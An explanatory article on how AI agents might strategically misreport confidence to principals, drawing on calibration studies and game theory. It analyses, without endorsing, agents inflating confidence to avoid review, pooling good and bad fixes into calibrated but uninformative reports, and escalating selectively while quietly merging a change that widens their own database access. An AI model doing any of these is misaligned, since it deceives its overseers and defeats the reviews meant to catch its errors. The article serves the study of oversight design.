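# Strategic misreporting of confidence by agents with divergent goals

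## What is a machine's confidence report used for, and what does relying on it assume?

Strategic misreporting of confidence means stating a probability of success other than the one the speaker believes, because the stated number affects what the speaker is allowed to do next. For example, a builder might tell a client he is sure about a wall he has doubts about, so that the client skips the surveyor. The same situation now arises with language models, which companies run as agents that write code, answer customers and change records with little supervision. Nobody has time to check every step, so an obvious way to choose what to check is to ask the agent how confident it is and review only the steps where it reports low confidence.

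The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for, and may review the agent's decisions. The agent can be a machine, a person or a firm. It counts as an agent here because it knows more about the case than the principal does and reports on it.

Suppose a coding agent has written a fix for a login service that keeps failing. It can merge the fix into the live code, or it can escalate, which means handing the fix to an engineer to review first. The agent estimates an 80% chance that the fix works, and this estimate is its confidence report. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a scheme that sends patches with low estimates to human reviewers and merges those with high estimates directly. They warn that the scheme becomes dangerous if the estimates are poor.

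### Where the line between acting and asking falls

Say that a review costs the principal an amount c, mostly the engineer's time, and that a faulty change which goes in unreviewed costs w, a larger amount. A change that works costs nothing. If p is the probability that the change works, merging without review has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. Escalating costs c whatever p is. So the agent should act alone when

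(1 − p)w < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/w.

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. With c = 1 and w = 4, it is 0.75. If a fix has a 90% chance of working, accepting it without review has an expected cost of 0.4, which is less than the review's cost of 1. At 60%, the expected cost is 1.6, so the review is worth the engineer's time. If a faulty change costs twenty times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 0.95. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives this derivation and proves that every other threshold has a higher expected cost.

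*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates a related rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Such a classifier should name a label only if the label's probability exceeds one minus the cost of declining, with the cost of an error set to one. The restatement also shows that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clear which side of the threshold it is on. If a principal reviews any change reported with confidence below 0.75, an agent that is 0.90 confident and reports 0.99 doesn't affect the decision, but one that is 0.70 confident and reports 0.80 gets its change through without the review it should have had.

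The derivation assumes that review always corrects the error, so the principal's only cost is c. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. If the reviewer gets the case right only with probability q, escalating costs c + (1 − q)w, and the threshold falls to q − c/w. With the same costs as before and a reviewer who is right nine times in ten, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.65. At q = 0.25 it reaches zero, and escalation is never worthwhile. A less reliable reviewer therefore justifies leaving more cases to the agent, even though the agent is no more accurate.

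*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that 130 of 203 respondents (64%) often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more freedom in architecture and security work were more likely to do this. The survey measured habits, not missed errors, so it doesn't give a value for q, but q = 1 looks optimistic.

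### Letting the machine apply the rule

The principal can keep the threshold private and compare each report with it herself. Alternatively, the agent can make the comparison and then either act or ask the principal. Software designers were working on the second arrangement long before language models existed.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses programs in which the user and the machine can each take the next step. Its example, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utility of each option is then a linear function of the probability, and the thresholds between doing nothing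 and asking, and between asking and acting, are where the lines cross. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, so the threshold for acting rises with the user's concentration. The probability is about what the user wants, not whether the program will succeed, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes programs, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version learned from examples when to decide and when to ask, and acted alone if its user did not reply within five minutes. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The researchers replaced this version with an expected-utility calculation that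 weighed how good the user's and the program's decisions would probably be, how likely the user was to answer in time, and how harmful it would be to keep colleagues waiting. Control could now pass back and forth between user and program. For example, Friday could ask the user, delay the meeting if no answer came, and then decide.

The early Friday agents made mistakes, but they had no interests of their own. Horvitz's thresholds select whatever is best for the user, and he wanted LookOut to have the manners of a "courteous butler". Scerri and colleagues assumed shared goals in their definition of the problem, in which the agent's primary goal is the success of the team's joint activity. Neither Horvitz nor Scerri's group had much reason to ask what happens if an agent's goals differ from those of its user or team.

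Deployed agents now decide on a large scale whether to continue a task or stop and ask the user. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined half a million sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 11% were to request approval or confirmation. Anthropic takes the higher rate of clarification on complex tasks as a sign of some calibration, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

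### Three ways to get a bad merge

When the coding agent merges a fix that it should have escalated, there are three possible explanations. It may not know its own chances. It may know them and apply the wrong threshold. Or it may know them and misstate them because it gains by doing so. ("Know", said of a machine, means only that its internal state carries the information and that its behaviour can draw on it.)

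In language models, at least somewhat older ones, the confidence estimate is separable from the rule for using it, and either can be wrong. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models factual multiple-choice questions with the option of not answering. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Boosting it made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more. Separately, they told models to abstain below a given level of confidence, and the models' behaviour changed in line with the level they set.

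An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. For example, eight in ten of the fixes it rates at 80% work. The threshold rule assumes calibration because its cutoff, 1 − c/w, applies to the actual chance of success. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also work out what happens when an agent is miscalibrated. If its estimates are all 0.15 too high and it acts when they exceed 0.75, it acts whenever the actual chance of success exceeds 0.60. The expected loss grows with the size of the error in either direction, since an underconfident agent wastes the engineer's time.

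Most measured errors in confidence reports are overestimates. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of the same model to inspect each finished patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's estimates clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked, and only about a fifth of the patches with estimates that high worked.

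The gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies widely between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested on command-line tasks was overconfident, by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 38 (Qwen3.5-9B). Overconfidence was slightly greater on a harder set of tasks. On question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same test, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

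Badly calibrated reports can still be informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its stated probabilities for the 87 conjectures that survived an audit averaged 0.617, but it settled nine of them (a rate of 0.103). Yet a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. A principal who took the probabilities at face value and applied a threshold of 0.75 would have approved 17 attempts, 13 of which failed. A principal who knew the model's record could have lowered every probability and kept the ranking.

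Marking down a machine's stated confidence works as long as its error stays the same. When Kaddour and colleagues refitted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to the known outcomes, the usual measure of the gap between stated and observed frequencies fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The corrected numbers were accurate on average but probably not very useful, because the original estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones.

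### Knowing the odds and drawing the line in the wrong place

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on records of real decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to implement it or escalate. To separate a model's threshold for escalating from its knowledge of its own accuracy, the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. They fitted a line to the escalation rates at different accuracies and used it to estimate the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold.

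| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. Under the formula, a threshold of 53% suits a job where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and a threshold of 92% suits one where an error costs about twelve times as much. The researchers specified no costs in these runs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a firm that replaces one model with another may change its review policy without noticing, and it can't predict the direction of the change from a model's size or family.

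For self-knowledge they removed the accuracy figure and inferred, from how often each model now escalated, what accuracy it was in effect assuming. In 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition, the assumed accuracy was above the real one. This is an indirect measure and inherits the noise of the escalation curves, several of which did not fall steadily. Still, the two faults plainly come apart. Mixtral 8x7B's assumed accuracy averaged 97%, far too high, and it escalated most cases anyway. GPT-5-mini's average was 80% against a real 78%, and it acted on almost anything. (Even that average flatters it: on some loan cases its estimate was 38 points too low, on some toxic comments 27 too high.)

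The threshold could be corrected. With errors four times as costly as reviews, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this to 63.9%, letting it reason at length without the costs left it at 61.9%, and doing both raised it to 78.8%. Doing both raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 64.7% to 87.1%. After fine-tuning on worked examples showing how to compute the expected cost from the accuracy figure in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, including on the film data, which the training had left out.

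Without the accuracy figure, however, the fine-tuned model's score dropped to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that number. The training had corrected its threshold but had not improved its knowledge of its own accuracy. All eight models are some way behind the current frontier, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

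### Misstating the odds for gain

Now suppose the coding agent knows that its fix has a 60% chance of working and that the engineer's threshold is 75%, but reports 80%. Better self-knowledge would not fix this, because it only helps the agent see when it needs to lie. Teaching it to weigh the consequences of errors would not help either. Discounting its reports may work for a while, but an agent that wants approval can respond by inflating them further. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) also distinguishes calibration problems from strategic ones, using an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates to it.

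The gain from misreporting can be whatever the machine's training rewarded, and need not involve anything like greed or a written plan. If training rewarded finishing tasks or retaining customers, a report that prevents a review may serve the agent's goal while harming the principal's.

Such misreporting takes two forms. The first is overstating confidence (or, equivalently, understating uncertainty), where the agent reports a probability higher than its own, as with the 80% above. The second is selective escalation, where the agent refers cases for review when that wouldn't hinder its goals and acts alone when it would. For example, a coding agent might ask the engineer about variable names and the wording of comments, but not ask before merging a change that widens its own access to the customer database. It can do this without ever reporting a false number, and an engineer who only counted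 how often it asked would think it conscientious.

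## What does an agent gain by overstating its confidence?

In this version of the login-fix example, the coding agent only reports a number. A review still reduces the principal's payoff by 1 and catches every fault, an unreviewed fault reduces it by 4, and the approval threshold is 0.75. The principal knows how the agent's fixes turn out in general, but not how good this one is. The agent knows its chance of success with this fix. It can report any number, the report doesn't commit it to anything, and the principal can't verify the number before she decides. Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk.

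In the extreme case, the agent would always rather merge the fix itself than hand it over, however poor the fix is. Some employees are in roughly this position. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) mentions loan officers, who typically earn a reward when a loan goes through, and division managers, who stand to gain when headquarters approves their projects.

### Why the reports stop carrying information

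Suppose the principal initially trusts the agent, approving any fix it rates above 0.75 and reviewing the rest. The agent then reports 0.9 whether a fix has a 20% or a 95% chance of working. Announcing a higher threshold of 0.95 doesn't help, because the agent then reports 0.96.

Let a(r) be the probability that the principal approves after report r. The agent wants approval just as much for a bad fix as for a good one, so its payoff from sending r is a(r), whatever the true chance of success. It therefore picks a report that maximizes a(r), and the same reports are best for the 20% fix and the 95% fix. Every report the agent actually sends must then lead to the same chance of approval. The principal can work this out too, and she decides as she would have if the agent had sent no report. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable outcome in which she ignores the reports because they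 carry no information she can use.

*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) states that, in equilibrium, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts must expect the same payoff from every message it sends. The agent may still reveal some information. For example, it could report 0.9 for some fixes and 0.95 for others, if the principal approves both. But the difference doesn't help her, since she does the same thing either way.

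### A poor track record and a good one

If the principal ignores the reports, she has to rely on the agent's general reputation. Suppose the agent's chance of success on each fix is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Half of its fixes fail, at a cost of 4 each, so approving everything would cost her an average of 2 per fix. Reviewing everything costs 1 per fix, so she does that. With honest reports, she would review only the three quarters of fixes whose chance of success is below 0.75, at an average cost of 0.75 per fix, and approve the rest. The approved fixes would fail 12.5% of the time, adding 0.25 × 4 × 0.125 = 0.125. Her total would be 0.875 per fix, slightly less than the cost of reviewing everything.

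Now take a better agent, whose fixes each have a chance of success equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so that 80% of them work. Approving everything costs her 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 per fix on average, and reviewing everything costs 1, so she approves everything. With honest reports, she would have reviewed the 37.5% of fixes whose chance of success is below 0.75 and approved the rest, at an average cost of 0.375 + 0.625 × 4 × 0.125 = 0.6875.

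| | Weaker agent (0 to 1) | Better agent (0.6 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with honest reports | 0.875 | 0.6875 |
| Cost of reviewing everything | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of approving everything | 2 | 0.8 |
| Share the agent merges alone, honest reports | 25% | 62.5% |
| Share the agent merges alone, inflated reports | 0% | 100% |

The better agent gains from its willingness to inflate its confidence, because it gets to merge even the fixes that the principal would have wanted to review. The weaker agent loses, because it could have merged a quarter of its fixes without review if the principal could have believed its reports. Now it can merge none without review, including those that are almost certain to work. Being honest about one very good fix doesn't help, since the principal can't tell an honest 0.95 from an inflated one.

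The lack of honest reports adds a similar amount to the principal's loss in both cases, 0.125 per fix with the weaker agent and 0.1125 with the better one. Her larger risk is believing the weaker agent's inflated reports. She then loses 2, which is 1 more than if she ignored them, and that difference is eight times what honest reports would have saved her.

Both sides, then, do worse than under honest reporting when the agent is the weaker one, but only the principal does worse when it is the better one. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) gives a general version of this contrast. When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, cheap talk leads to an efficient outcome (one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse) only if the sender is certain to get its favorite decision.

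The principal may not know whether her agent inflates its confidence. Suppose that a share h of agents report honestly and the others always claim to be above the threshold. With the weaker kind of agent, her average loss from believing every such claim is 0.875h + 2(1 − h). This is less than 1 only if h is greater than 8/9, so listening makes sense only if she thinks that about nine in ten agents or more are honest. With the better kind, her average loss from listening is at most 0.8, and she gains from listening if any agents are honest.

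Arghal and colleagues prove a result of the same form for the last round of their delegation game, in which a user either does a task herself or pays an agent that may fail. She delegates after a report of high confidence if the odds that the task is easy, rather than hard with the agent bluffing, are above a fixed threshold. Below that threshold, she does the task herself, whatever the agent reports. If the agent has a very good reputation for ability, there is also an equilibrium in which she delegates even after a report of low confidence.

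### An agent with a threshold of its own

Few agents would want to merge a fix that is sure to break the login page. A more realistic agent shares the principal's costs but also gets some benefit, b, whenever it acts alone. This benefit is its stake in approval. The agent prefers to act alone when 4(1 − p) < 1 + b, so it has its own threshold:

t = 0.75 − b/4.

When b = 0, the two thresholds are the same. When b = 3, t is zero, so the agent always wants to act, as in the earlier case.

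Suppose the agent can send one of two messages, "act" or "escalate". Garfagnini and colleagues prove that more messages wouldn't change the outcome if there are only two possible decisions and the principal has no information of her own. The weaker agent sends "act" for every fix whose probability of working is above t, and these fixes work with an average probability of (1 + t)/2. The principal will go along only if that average is at least 0.75, so t must be at least 0.5. This requires the agent's stake, b, to be at most 1, the cost of one review.

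When "act" is credible, the principal pays for reviews on a share t of the fixes and bears the failures among the rest, for a total cost of t + 2(1 − t)². At t = 0.75 this gives the 0.875 of honest reporting. At t = 0.6 the cost is 0.92, and the agent merges 40% of its fixes alone, compared with the 25% the principal would have chosen. She knows that some of these are below her threshold, but the good ones make up for them. At t = 0.5 the cost reaches 1, the same as reviewing everything, so she gains nothing from listening to the agent. If the agent wants to merge 60% of its fixes alone (t = 0.4), the cost of listening would be 1.12, so she reviews everything and the agent merges none alone.

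The better agent doesn't have this problem, because the principal would approve its fixes anyway. She has no reason to doubt it when it says "escalate", since it would rather act. If its threshold is 0.7, it escalates the worst quarter of its fixes and her loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7, close to the 0.6875 of honest reporting.

Garfagnini and colleagues find the same asymmetry in a model where a principal accepts or rejects a project on the advice of an agent who gets an extra benefit when a good project goes ahead. If the principal would reject the project without advice, she follows the advice only when the agent's bias is small enough. If she would accept it without advice, the agent's advice is informative however large the bias. The second result depends on the assumption that the agent sometimes sees evidence so bad that even a strongly biased agent advises against the project. That assumption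 fails for the better coding agent if its own threshold is below 0.6. It never has a fix below 0.6, so it never escalates and the principal learns nothing.

If an agent is too biased for the principal to believe, but could bind itself to a smaller bias before seeing any evidence, it would choose the largest bias that she would still accept. In the coding example, the weaker agent with a threshold of 0.2 would bind itself to a threshold of 0.5. It would then merge half of its fixes alone instead of none.

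### Calibrated reports that hide what the agent knows

The weaker agent can use the same arrangement with numerical reports. It reports 0.75 for every fix whose chance of working is above 0.5 and 0.25 for every fix whose chance is below 0.5. These reports are perfectly calibrated, since the fixes it rates at 0.75 work 75% of the time and those it rates at 0.25 work 25% of the time. Yet the agent gets half of its fixes approved, twice as many as it would with honest reports. The principal's expected loss is 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the approved half and another 0.5 for the reviewed half. The total is 1, the same as if she ignored the agent and reviewed everything.

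The agent overstates its confidence in its middling fixes and understates its confidence in its best ones. It can pass off a fix with a 55% chance of working as a 75% one because it also reports 75% for a fix with a 95% chance, and the two errors cancel out.

The better agent can get its fixes approved even more easily. If it reports 0.8 for every fix, it is perfectly calibrated, and the principal approves every fix at a cost of 0.8. She learns nothing beyond what she already knew from its track record.

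Feng and Tang (2025) give a similar example in *Persuasive Calibration*. Two kinds of event are equally common, and the outcome of interest follows the first kind 30% of the time and the second 90%. A forecaster who reports 0.3 for the first kind and 0.9 for the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who always reports 0.6. Someone who acts whenever the forecast is above 0.5 would act every time with the second forecaster, but only half the time with the first.

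If a principal finds that her agent is well calibrated, she can rule out the kind of misreporting where fixes rated at 0.9 work only 60% of the time. But the agent may still be giving good and bad fixes the same rating to get the bad ones accepted. She can't see this directly from the record of outcomes, because each fix either works or fails. A group of fixes with a 75% success rate looks the same whether each had a 75% chance of working or the chances ranged from 50% to 100%.

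The principal can do better if she can sort the fixes herself. Suppose the better agent's interface fixes have chances of working between 0.8 and 1, its database fixes have chances between 0.6 and 0.8, and the two kinds are equally common. The agent's constant 0.8 is now wrong for both kinds, because interface fixes work 90% of the time and database fixes 70%. If she insists on calibration within each kind, she can approve the interface fixes and review the database ones, at a cost of 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. The agent could still report 0.75 for the better half of the database fixes and get them approved, but approving a fix with that chance costs her the same as reviewing it, so her average cost stays at 0.7. This stricter requirement, which computer scientists call multicalibration, helps only to the extent that the principal can tell the kinds apart. Feng and Tang suggest it as an extension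 of their model.

### Why the agent has to bind itself

If there is only one decision, the weaker agent has an incentive to break its own scheme. When its fix has a 30% chance of working, the scheme requires it to report 0.25 and accept a review, but it would rather report 0.75 and merge. The principal knows this, so she stops believing reports of 0.75, and the reports become uninformative again. The scheme works only if the agent has commitment, the ability to choose a reporting rule before it sees the case and keep to it afterwards.

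*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses what a sender can achieve with this kind of commitment. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence the judge would always acquit, and a fully revealing investigation would lead her to convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but he must report the full result.

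The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of the defendants in those cases are guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Similarly, the coding agent reports 0.75, the lowest number that still gets approval, for as many fixes as it can.

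If the prosecutor could announce whatever he liked, he would always announce guilt and the judge would always acquit. Commitment therefore helps him a great deal, as it does the weaker coding agent. The better agent gains nothing from commitment because it already gets everything approved. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts gains from commitment unless the sender could have done equally well in an uninformative equilibrium.

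Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game. The weaker agent can therefore get at most half, however it words its reports, as long as the principal reasons correctly. A principal who takes inflated reports at face value would give it much more.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think their assumption is reasonable in some real settings. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, schools choose a grading policy before they know the grades, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to publish it. A company that published its agent's reporting rule and let outsiders verify that the agent follows it would be in a similar position, but an agent that chooses its report afresh each time would not be.

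### What a calibration test allows

A long-run calibration test can partly replace commitment. Suppose the principal keeps a log and stops listening if the fixes that the agent rates at 0.75 work clearly less than 75% of the time. If the agent cares enough about future approvals, it has to limit its overstatements. It can rate a 55% fix at 0.75 only if it also rates a 95% fix at 0.75 to offset it. Feng and Tang describe calibration as a weaker form of commitment for this reason. The forecaster doesn't have to announce a rule and can produce its numbers however it likes, as long as they pass the test. The person relying on those numbers can act on them without knowing the rule or doing any Bayesian reasoning.

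Any real test needs some tolerance, because success rates vary by chance. Feng and Tang let the forecaster's stated probabilities differ from the true rates by up to a fixed amount on average, and work out the forecaster's best strategy within that limit. If the tolerance is zero, the problem is the same as the prosecutor's. If it is positive and the forecaster's payoff depends only on what it reports, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones, and stay exactly calibrated in the middle.

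Neural networks are often overconfident. One suggestion is that incentives could explain this, if the network's training objective is treated as a forecaster's payoff. But networks can be overconfident for many other reasons, so overconfidence alone is weak evidence of strategic misreporting.

Even a small tolerance for error can hurt the principal. Suppose the weaker agent reports 0.75 for every fix whose chance of working is above 0.4, and reports accurately on the rest. The fixes it rates at 0.75 work 70% of the time, so the error is 0.05 on 60% of the fixes, or 0.03 on average. If the principal accepts this error and acts on the reports, her expected loss is 0.6 × 4 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.12, which is more than if she threw the reports away. In practice, an average error of 0.03 would look very good next to the 0.42 of GPT-5.2-Codex's raw estimates.

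A larger tolerance for miscalibration isn't always worse for the principal who relies on the forecasts. Feng and Tang construct a case in which the principal does strictly better with a slightly miscalibrated forecaster than with a perfectly calibrated one, because the extra freedom changes which strategy suits the forecaster best. To work out how much harm a strategic agent does, a principal therefore needs to know which decisions its errors change, as well as its calibration error.

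### How people respond to stated uncertainty

The principal in these calculations understands the agent's incentives and discounts its reports accordingly. Real users are less consistent. In the *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) experiment, people worked with a language model's answers and could verify them through links or a search tool. Many verified often even when the interface showed no information about uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Several mentioned wrong answers they had received before. They were judging the model by its general reputation, as the principal judges the weaker agent.

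Twenty-one participants saw information about the model's uncertainty but still didn't verify its answers. Some said they trusted the AI, and others said the answers seemed reliable and complete. Twelve of the 21 saw uncertainty for relations within the answer, five for the answer as a whole, and four for individual tokens (words or parts of words). The numbers are small, but they suggest that some people treat a detailed display of uncertainty as a reason to be less careful.

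Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* that designers should treat displays of an assistant's uncertainty as moves in a repeated game. The assistant sends a recommendation with a signal of its uncertainty, and the user either accepts the recommendation or makes the effort to verify it. Over time the user settles into a policy about when to rely on the assistant, which depends on both the signal and what the interface reveals and rewards.

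Arghal and colleagues summarise a pilot study with 180 participants in which researchers added feedback after every item and a scoring rule that rewarded or penalised the user. With these additions, participants verified more and blindly accepted wrong recommendations about half as often. So people can learn to be more careful about accepting wrong answers, at least when they find out promptly whether the assistant was right and have something to lose. An engineer who merges a fix, however, may not learn for weeks that it was faulty.

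The pilot also kept the assistant's rule for signalling uncertainty fixed, so it tested only the users. An agent that benefits from approval would have a reason to change its reports once users started to verify more.

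## How much can a biased agent still credibly say?

An engineer can usually vary how closely she checks an agent's fix. Depending on how confident the agent says it is, she can read the fix line by line, skim it, or only glance at the test results. An agent that wants slightly less checking than she does may still admit that a fix is weak, because if it overstated its confidence too much, the fix would get less checking than the agent itself wants.

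Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased agent can use cheap talk to credibly report which of a few intervals the truth lies in, but not where in that interval.

### The set-up

Let t be the agent's true probability that its fix works. The principal knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After hearing the report, she chooses the agent's level of freedom, a, from 0 (she reads every line) to 1 (she checks nothing). She wants the freedom to match the probability, so her loss is (a − t)². The agent wants slightly more freedom, by an amount b, so its loss is (a − t − b)². Both sides know this bias b. If b = 0.12 and the fix has a 60% chance of working, she wants to choose 0.60 and the agent wants her to choose 0.72.

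Because the losses are squared, her best response to any report is the average of t over the cases in which the agent sends that report. The units are arbitrary, so these losses can't be compared with the review costs in the yes-or-no case.

### Why exact reports unravel

Suppose the principal believes exact reports. The agent with the 60% fix then reports 72% and gets what it wants. If the principal works out that its reports are 12 points too high and starts subtracting 12, the agent starts adding 24. No correction solves this, because whatever rule she uses to turn reports back into exact probabilities, the agent can send the report she will read as a probability b higher than its own.

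For reports to stay credible, the decisions they lead to have to be some distance apart. Take two decisions, a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the lower. The agent prefers a₁ only if its own ideal, t + b, is below the midpoint between them, which means that t is below (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b. This holds for every case in which it chooses a₁, so it also holds for the average of those cases, and that average is a₁ itself. Rearranging gives

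a₂ − a₁ ≥ 2b.

With b = 0.12, any two decisions must be at least 0.24 apart, and only a few fit between 0 and 1.

### How wide the intervals are

The agent wants more freedom for better fixes, so the cases that lead to each decision form an interval. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. The principal responds to each report with the midpoint of its interval:

aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2.

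An agent exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the decisions on either side. Otherwise, agents near the boundary would switch reports and the boundary would move. Its ideal is therefore halfway between them:

tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2.

Substituting the midpoints into this condition gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

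2bN(N − 1) < 1.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the intervals for four sizes of bias. The last row of the table follows from the same condition, because at b = 1/4 the lower of two intervals would have no length.

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Boundaries | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
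| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

### A vocabulary of two words

At b = 0.12 the agent has two credible reports, "low" and "high". It reports "low" when its fix has a chance of working below (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and "high" when the chance is above that. The principal responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63. An agent whose fix has a 20% chance of working wants a response of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it reports "low". At 30% it wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it reports "high".

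Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12, and t falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her expected loss is therefore 0.26³/12 + 0.74³/12, or about 0.035, and nearly all of it comes from cases where the message is "high". With no information she would choose 0.5 every time and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so hearing one of two possible messages cuts it by more than half.

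The agent's expected loss is always b² (0.0144) more than hers. It loses 0.098 with no information and 0.050 with two words, but would lose only 0.014 if she knew t exactly, so it would commit to complete honesty if it could. By contrast, the best commitment for the coding agent that faced a yes-or-no decision was to mix good and bad fixes together.

The principal would also gain if she could commit to taking every report at face value. The agent would then overstate by 0.12, and she would lose only about 0.013, roughly what she would lose by letting the agent decide. But once she has heard the report, she wants to subtract the 0.12, and the agent knows this when reporting.

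### What "93%" is worth

The theory doesn't tie the intervals to particular words. The agent could say "93%" whenever t is above 0.26, and the principal would understand it as "high". In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) ask what would stop an agent with the best possible case from saying so. If every agent in the top interval makes that same claim, almost all of them are lying, but the principal still correctly infers that t is above 0.26.

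The agent's report can still lead the decision-maker to a worse decision than another report would have. When a fix has between a 26% and 38% chance of working, the agent says "high" and she chooses 0.63, although 0.13 would have been closer to what she wants.

The meaning of a word also depends on the bias. "Low" covers all values below 0.26 when b = 0.12, but only those below 0.10 when b = 0.2.

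Even a very small bias makes high reports vague. At b = 0.01, the top interval runs from 0.74 to 1, so the agent can't credibly distinguish a fix with a 76% chance of working from one with a 99% chance. For the top interval to start at 0.9, the bias would have to be about 0.00125. Because the intervals widen as confidence rises, an agent that wants more freedom can be fairly precise about its poor fixes but not about its good ones. If the agent is moderately biased, an engineer who believes it when it admits doubt and reads everything else as "probably fine" is using all the information she can expect to get.

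### Why talk may fail even when it could work

The table gives the largest number of intervals, but smaller numbers are also stable. With b = 0.04, the agent and the principal could settle on one, two, three or four intervals. A single interval is the uninformative equilibrium, which exists in every cheap-talk game, even when both sides want the same thing. If the principal ignores the reports, the agent has no reason to make them informative, and if they aren't informative, the principal is right to ignore them. A team that has learned to skip its agent's confidence figures could remain in this equilibrium, although both sides would do better with some communication.

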